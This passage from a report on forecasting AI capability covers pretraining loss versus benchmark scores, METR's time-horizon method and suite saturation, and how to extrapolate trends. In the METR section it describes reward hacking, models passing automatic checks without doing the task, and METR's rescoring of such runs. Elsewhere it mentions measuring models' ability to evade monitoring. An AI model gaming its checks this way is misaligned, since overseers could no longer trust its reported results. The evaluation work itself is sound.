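| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

On average, the share of new models below the curve differed from the expected 98% by about 2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the relationship lasts from one generation of models to the next. However, the team checked each new period only over the range of compute that the earlier period also covered, so the result doesn't show whether the curve extends to larger models.

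The mathematics curve shifted substantially. In a related analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. Training such a model on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 53.9% in the table is probably far too low for the newest models with similar compute.

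The attainable MMLU-Pro score for models with 13 billion parameters also rose, from 15% to 52%, although the curve for compute did not change. This is probably because developers began training models of that size on many more tokens, which increases compute but not the parameter count.

Post-training seems to explain the difference between mathematics and knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, models with only pretraining already scored close to the curve. On MATH Level 5 they scored far below it, so better post-training could add much more. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could raise any of the curves at fixed compute. The upper end of the S-shaped curve therefore reflects what developers had achieved with the methods of the time, not a real limit.

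Their results also support predicting the best attainable score rather than the score of a particular base model (a model before post-training). When they ranked base models by compute, a model scored lower than the one ranked just below it in roughly 30% of cases. For the best post-trained scores, this happened in about 5% of cases. Part of that improvement comes from taking the best score in a group, which removes much of the noise, but forecasters can do the same.

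### Reinforcement learning and the link between loss and capability

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. From 2024, developers used it on a large scale to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effect of this training because developers measure that loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins.

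On the ten-step task, a model with 80% accuracy per step scores 11%. If it learns to check each step reliably and retry a wrong step once, and the second attempt is as accurate as the first, its accuracy per step rises to 96% and its score to 66%. The base model's loss stays the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss figures for their models in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the work on the 2020 scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Both reported log-perplexity, which is another name for the average loss per token.

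The scores in the table below use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports on Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
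| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units. The index scores aren't perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

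GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's August model likewise has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower score. The models that also appear in Epoch AI's public version of the index rank similarly there, where o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Anyone who had predicted capabilities from loss alone would have expected stagnation.

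#### OpenAI's reading

Pachocki regards predicting text as the source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of "harnessing" it. He therefore proposes loss as a common measure of progress, and suggests that companies agree not to pass certain loss levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心, he favors loss because it sums up many abilities in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. His other reason is that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may give them early warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed.

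OpenAI's history provides some evidence that training loss can predict task performance. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) stresses that the measure reflects next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds its close relationship to perceived performance in practice fascinating.

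Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast is much weaker than a forecast of the loss itself, because there is no tested formula for predicting which abilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted at what loss the existing abilities would appear.

#### Anthropic's reading

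Kaplan says loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit on its own. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss usually sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

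Even the lower bound is hard to extrapolate. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models, so their scores roughly indicate what to expect at a given loss without large-scale reinforcement learning. A straight line through the two rises by 10 points for every 0.028 that the loss falls. At GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, the line predicts a score of 178, slightly above the actual 176. Astra presumably also gained from reinforcement learning, so the line must be too steep to serve as a lower bound that far from the two points.

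Kaplan adds that developers can easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and adding other training objectives. This also matters to forecasters who aren't interested in limits, because a training change made for other reasons could affect the loss without affecting the scores. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including its index score, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

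Kaplan considers training compute an even worse guide than loss. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He attributes much of the progress to better algorithms. Zhang and colleagues found stable curves for compute using public models released through 2025, so their results don't show whether the curves are also stable for these newer models.

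#### How much capability changes at a fixed loss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the effect on the index score of everything except the base model's loss. He took 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of their base models on text newer than their training data. He fitted the index score as a linear function of this loss and the release date.

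At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement was not explained by lower loss. Release date is a proxy for one or more omitted variables, such as better reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought. The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores, but Ivanov didn't report a test on later models. He is also unsure whether the result would hold for the leading closed models, or if a limit on loss pushed developers to put all their effort into post-training.

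OpenAI's figures suggest that the capability gained from a given drop in loss can change quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Epoch AI's public index had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If each drop in loss had kept producing the same gain on the index, the index would have started rising by about 100 points a year. 机器之心 reports that it did not speed up by anywhere near the same factor.

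Part of the change could come from the measurement. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and newer models train on more code than older ones. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o might also have affected the figures, and says the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact. Ivanov's results are some evidence against the code explanation, since he got nearly the same answer with code, web pages and a mixture of other text. But he tested other developers' models, so OpenAI would have to publish its losses on several kinds of text to settle the question.

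## Checking what the measure can still register

The doubts about OpenAI's loss figures illustrate a general problem. A trend can bend because of the measurement even when the models' progress hasn't changed. A common cause is a test without enough hard questions. Once models answer every question correctly, a better model can't score higher, so scores level off even though models are still improving.

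METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began to run out of hard tasks in early 2026. Its highest time horizon estimates became so uncertain that METR labelled them unreliable, but the chart didn't flatten, because the time horizon has no maximum value.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

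1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. (This averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow attempt has less influence.) Where it has no reliable times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.
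3. It runs each model several times on each task and records every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. It fits a curve for each model that gives the probability of success on a task of any length.

The curve is logistic, or S-shaped. The formula in a research note by METR can be rearranged as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 0.6, that is about a tenth of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

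METR calculates the confidence interval by drawing random samples from its own tasks and the models' attempts at them, refitting the curve to each sample, and reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks the suite contains, but not for errors in the human times.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone doesn't determine which tasks a model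 can do, so the choice of tasks has a large effect on the measured horizon.

### How the task suite ran out

The first version of the suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, of which 14 would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. The new tasks narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, then the model with the longest measured horizon. Its estimated horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

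The improvement lasted about a month. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, which was under 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which Opus 4.6 had solved at least once. In its progress report for that month, METR called the expanded suite nearly saturated.

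The logistic formula shows why the interval is so wide. These are the success rates it gives for the estimate and the two ends of the interval, assuming a slope of 0.6 for all three:

| Length of task | 50% horizon of 5.3 hours | 12 hours | 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 82% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 54% | 66% | 84% |
| 16 hours | 34% | 46% | 70% |

The suite had too few long tasks to estimate the horizon precisely. A twelvefold range of horizons corresponds to success rates between 34% and 70% on 16-hour tasks. With only 19 tasks of roughly that length, and a model that tends to pass or fail a given task consistently, the choice of tasks alone would typically move the success rate by about 11 percentage points either way.

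METR's research note tested how far the estimate for Opus 4.6 also depended on choices in the analysis:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | From 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | From 12 hours to 9 hours |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
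| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Published tasks make up about 15% of the suite. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon dropped sharply. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The model might have seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and the model also did well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon.

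Counting every short task as a success lowered Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by a quarter, even though it credited the model with more successes. Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the success rate it predicts for very long tasks. Failures on tasks of a few minutes had therefore raised an estimate about tasks of half a day.

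The correction for noise is needed because human times vary a lot. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high.

Correcting for failed human attempts moves the estimates the other way. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that defeated most people can look shorter than it should. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. It also found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely affect the estimated growth rate.

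Two evaluators could also report different horizons from the same attempts if they have different rules for cheating. A model sometimes passes the automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, because a model that runs out can fail a task it could have finished.

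On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. The notice describes the range in which the suite is reliable, not a limit on what the models can do.

Replacing the suite extends that domain, but it can also change the readings for old models. Between the first version and Time Horizon 1.1, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one, though neither model had changed. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

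### Equal multiples that are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested whether the two rises are equally hard for AI. It used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans.

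METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A small improvement can therefore move a model across the whole flat stretch, making its horizon appear to jump.

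Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The curves predicted success better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two versions nearly coincide, so the correction hardly changes the recent estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a single ability score for each model without using the time humans take to complete the tasks. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a better guide to which of two models is more capable, and by how much, than to how long a task either can complete.

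The flat stretch was visible only because the suite has many tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than those in the suite may include other flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

Cotra, who works at METR, gives a reason why, past some length, longer projects may be little harder for AI agents. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a project that takes one person a year nearly always divides into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and also divide larger projects among themselves, they might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Their time horizon would then go from weeks to years with little further improvement. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues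 has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

### Longer tasks and tasks that require judgment

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with tasks far longer than those in the earlier one (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was still growing exponentially.

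The trouble above 16 hours therefore came from the suite, because longer tasks could still measure improvement in the models beyond that point. Testing with longer tasks is the most direct way to tell whether a measure has reached the end of its range or the models have changed, although METR took about half a year to get from the notice in May to the new results.

The update also included open-ended tasks relevant to AI research, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

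Even so, newer models had improved at designing tests. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and missed this improvement, much as all-or-nothing scoring of arithmetic hid the gradual progress of small models. But ratings by METR's staff are harder to turn into a trend than pass rates. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

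Part of the difference may come from training. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. If training does contribute to the difference, a suite of checkable tasks would overstate progress on other tasks, even if it included many long ones.

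### From the test suite to real work

Extending a measure's range doesn't establish that it predicts performance on other tasks. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's 8-hour day. METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and agents do worse when tasks are messy or when people judge the whole result. The same problem affects other tests that use METR's method. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits horizons to mathematics problems and describes them as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the choice of human times and the type of problem.

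*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) presents data on the work OpenAI's own researchers delegate to AI agents. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs, but a 75% failure rate for complex code that runs finished models.

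Even these figures may overstate how well the agents perform. OpenAI's previous report, from September, left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. The Rundown AI noted that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed a person to intervene.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with estimates based on benchmarks. He found that, for the same models, the estimated horizon at 80% success was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. He also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

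The gap also appears at the 50% level. If the delegated tasks in the two-to-four-hour group took three hours on average, a logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures (46% success at three hours and 80% at 12 minutes) gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's 50% estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is 15 to 20 times as long.

Naam discusses three objections to his argument, which differ in how much they could change the result.

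#### The benchmark estimate may be wrong

Naam compared the internal data with horizons he estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with horizons METR had measured. This conversion extends METR's scale to models beyond the range of its old suite. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR's new suite gave about one week for GPT-6 Astra. The 133-fold ratio is therefore probably too high.

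The 33-fold ratio implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours and a 50% horizon of about 66 hours, which is much closer to METR's result.

#### Anthropic may be far ahead

Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures. If Anthropic's models were much better at real work than OpenAI's and Google's, comparing the best benchmark estimate with the other two companies' internal data would exaggerate the gap. This objection applies to the 133-fold ratio but not the 33-fold one, which compares estimates and results for the same models.

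#### Some tasks may be impossible

Researchers may give an agent a task that nobody could complete, for example because the idea behind it doesn't work. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. Even a small share of them would greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. If one in ten of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, an observed success rate of 80% would mean 89% on the rest, and the 80% horizon for the possible tasks would be about 30 minutes instead of 12. The 33-fold ratio would fall to about 13-fold. If one in five were impossible, a perfect agent would only just reach 80%, and any real agent's 80% horizon would be close to zero.

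METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times people who have never seen the project, and says its figures probably overestimate how long the work takes an expert who knows it. If OpenAI's figures refer to its own researchers, a task they would finish in two hours might take METR's contractors much longer. Measuring both sets of tasks the same way would then narrow the gap further.

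These corrections probably don't remove the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organization expects of an employee. METR's results on judgment also suggest that a gap remains. The evidence supports using METR's horizon to compare models on checkable tasks, but the success rate on a company's own tasks is a better guide to how much of its work agents can take over, as long as somebody has checked how many of those tasks were possible.

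### Checks before reading a plateau or a jump as real

- Count the tasks that the best model still fails. If there are only a few, a plateau may mean that the test has run out.
- Compare the top of the confidence interval with the longest or hardest task. An interval that extends well past it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.
- Refit with another reasonable curve, and without the public tasks or any single family of tasks. Distrust a jump that is smaller than the changes this produces.
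- Look at the raw success rates as well as the converted score. A large jump in time horizon may correspond to a small improvement on tasks of similar difficulty.
- When the test changes, run some older models on the new version before joining the two series.
- Find out how the evaluator scored cheating, and whether any model ran out of time or tokens.
- Look for the same change on a second measure that still has room at the top, preferably one based on real work.

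## Extending a capability trend through time

Forecasting from a capability measure requires choosing a curve to extend, even when the measure has plenty of range left. Most charts of AI capability put model release dates on the horizontal axis. Forecasters usually choose between exponential growth, an S-shaped curve that levels off, and growth faster than exponential. Two of these curves can agree closely for a year and differ by a factor of hundreds after three years.

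### What the date stands for

AI models improve over time because developers buy more training compute, find better methods and put more people to work on the problem. These inputs have grown fairly steadily for years, so the date works as a rough substitute for them. The capability trend should last as long as the inputs' combined growth does.

Suppose the time horizon doubles whenever "effective compute" (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods) grows fourfold. If training compute and efficiency each grow fourfold a year, effective compute grows 16-fold and the horizon doubles every six months. If training compute then grows only twofold a year, the doubling time lengthens to eight months. A forecaster couldn't have predicted this slowdown from the earlier points, because they would lie on a perfect exponential. Nor could the forecaster have used them to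 work out how much each input contributed, since the two had always risen together.

Some inputs can grow quickly only for a while. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and increases that amount twentyfold a year while its total training compute grows fourfold. The share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. It would pass 100% during the third year, so from then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. If its growth was driving the capability trend, the trend will slow, even though AI has not reached a limit.

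Revenue is another input, because it pays for compute. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Neither of the two main companies had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. This shift can raise the total's growth rate towards tenfold a year but not past it, so a forecaster who extrapolated the acceleration would soon overshoot.

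### Exponential growth and its changing doubling time

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. METR's first estimate of the time horizon's doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months for the period since 2019. Its expanded task suite of January 2026 gave about 4.3 months for recent models. Faisal reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues gave about 3.6 months. At those rates, the horizon grows 3.3-fold, 6.9-fold and 10-fold a year, respectively.

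The three estimates cover different periods and METR changed its tasks in between, so they aren't a clean test of whether growth sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, compared periods and got doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for a larger speed-up, with developers scaling up reinforcement learning so fast that the horizon would reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

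The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, and ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. He couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth was faster than the chart shows.

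Errors that affect only recent models do change the slope, though often only slightly. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting had cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on early models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. METR estimates horizons of about 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which are more than seven doublings apart. Cutting only the later estimate by 20% would therefore lengthen the average doubling time between them by about 4%.

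Measuring tasks by human time may understate the acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is roughly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. This exaggerates the progress of GPT-4-era models but not that of the 2025 and 2026 models, which were already beyond that range. If the vertical axis showed difficulty for AI instead, earlier progress would look slower and the later speed-up larger.

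### S-shaped curves

An S-shaped curve starts out almost exponential, reaches its steepest point halfway up (the inflection), and then flattens towards a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and d is the model's release date. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling. δ₁ sets how fast the curve rises, and δ₂ sets when it rises. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

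The paper doesn't give a value for γ, the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it because the curve is at exactly half its ceiling on the inflection date. The leading models just before and after that date were OpenAI's o3, released in April, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists their horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling these horizons gives an implied ceiling between 3 and 4 hours.

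One model's estimated horizon had already passed the ceiling. METR's update log shows that it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. METR estimated the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the task suite it used then, but the interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so that result alone couldn't rule out the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of about 12 hours. METR had changed its suite by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about half. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion puts it at 5 or 6 hours, only half of Opus 4.6's estimate. By November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week.

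#### Squared error on raw hours

The early inflection came largely from how the team measured error. They minimized the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. On METR's original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. If a curve is 20% off for both, its errors are 1.7 and 27.6 minutes, and after squaring, the GPT-5 error counts 264 times as much.

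The models of 2019 to 2023 therefore had almost no influence on the S-curve. The fit depended on the last few models, whose horizons in raw minutes rose roughly in a straight line, much like the nearly straight middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic scale, a 20% error counts the same for every model, so the long exponential history fully influences the fit.

The same choice of scale decided the paper's comparison between curves. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR hadn't tried to minimize errors in minutes. Using logarithms also has a drawback, since it gives the oldest and least relevant models as much weight as the newest. But for a quantity that has grown by a factor of thousands, it usually makes more sense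 to minimize proportional error.

#### Why the ceiling is hard to see from below

METR rejects S-curves partly because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data because a logistic S-curve starts out very close to an exponential. The percentage by which it falls below the original exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10%.

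METR's estimates for leading models are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a 10% shortfall would be very hard to detect. A horizon of 40 hours would look much the same with a ceiling of 400 hours as with no ceiling. The lack of a visible bend is therefore good evidence against a ceiling just above current models, but very weak evidence against one ten times higher.

#### Products of S-curves

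Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They suppose that overall capability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. Their theorem covers k such curves with evenly spaced inflections:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

A curve grows roughly as eˣ when x is far below its inflection and is roughly constant at 1 when x is far above it. So before the first inflection, all k curves are growing and the product rises as e^(kx). Each inflection leaves one fewer curve growing. After the last inflection, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling. In this model, progress continues only if somebody adds a new technology.

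The theorem is correct, but it predicts a trend that slows in steps. With three technologies, the doubling time becomes 1.5 times its original length after the first inflection and three times its original length after the second, but METR's doubling time has become shorter. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of technologies, which guarantees a plateau, so it can't be evidence that one is coming.

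For the data, the team used a more flexible version with two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the model's capability without reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason, so growth can speed up once models start reasoning. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This version matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off, so it's a fairer test of the idea than the single S-curve. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives about 6.7 hours for that July. Reasoning was just past its halfway point by then, so if base capability had almost stopped growing, the ceiling can't have been much above 13 hours, about a third of a working week.

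The team said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They partly succeeded, since even a fit as good as METR's, which explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, can't exclude a later plateau. But the plateaus they fitted were too low.

### Faster than exponential growth

If a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, it follows a hyperbola:

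N = b/(t₀ − t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and N becomes infinite at the date t₀, which is impossible for any real quantity. The formula must therefore fail by t₀ at the latest, just as Fermi's theory must fail by the energy at which it contradicts itself, and it may fail much sooner.

#### The population curve that ended in November 2026

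In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a hyperbola for world population in the journal *Science*. They fitted it to estimates going back about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population was then a little over 8 billion.

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
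|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For thirty years the formula seemed, if anything, to underestimate the population. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, then fell as people had fewer children. The formula required the rate to keep rising, to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Someone watching the growth rate could have seen the failure by about 1980, whereas the population didn't drop below the curve until the mid-1990s. For an AI trend, too, a plot of the doubling time over successive periods will usually show a change before a plot of the horizon does.

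#### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, drew on a model in which METR's time horizon could grow faster than exponentially. In the faster-than-exponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so all future doublings together would take ten times as long as the first.

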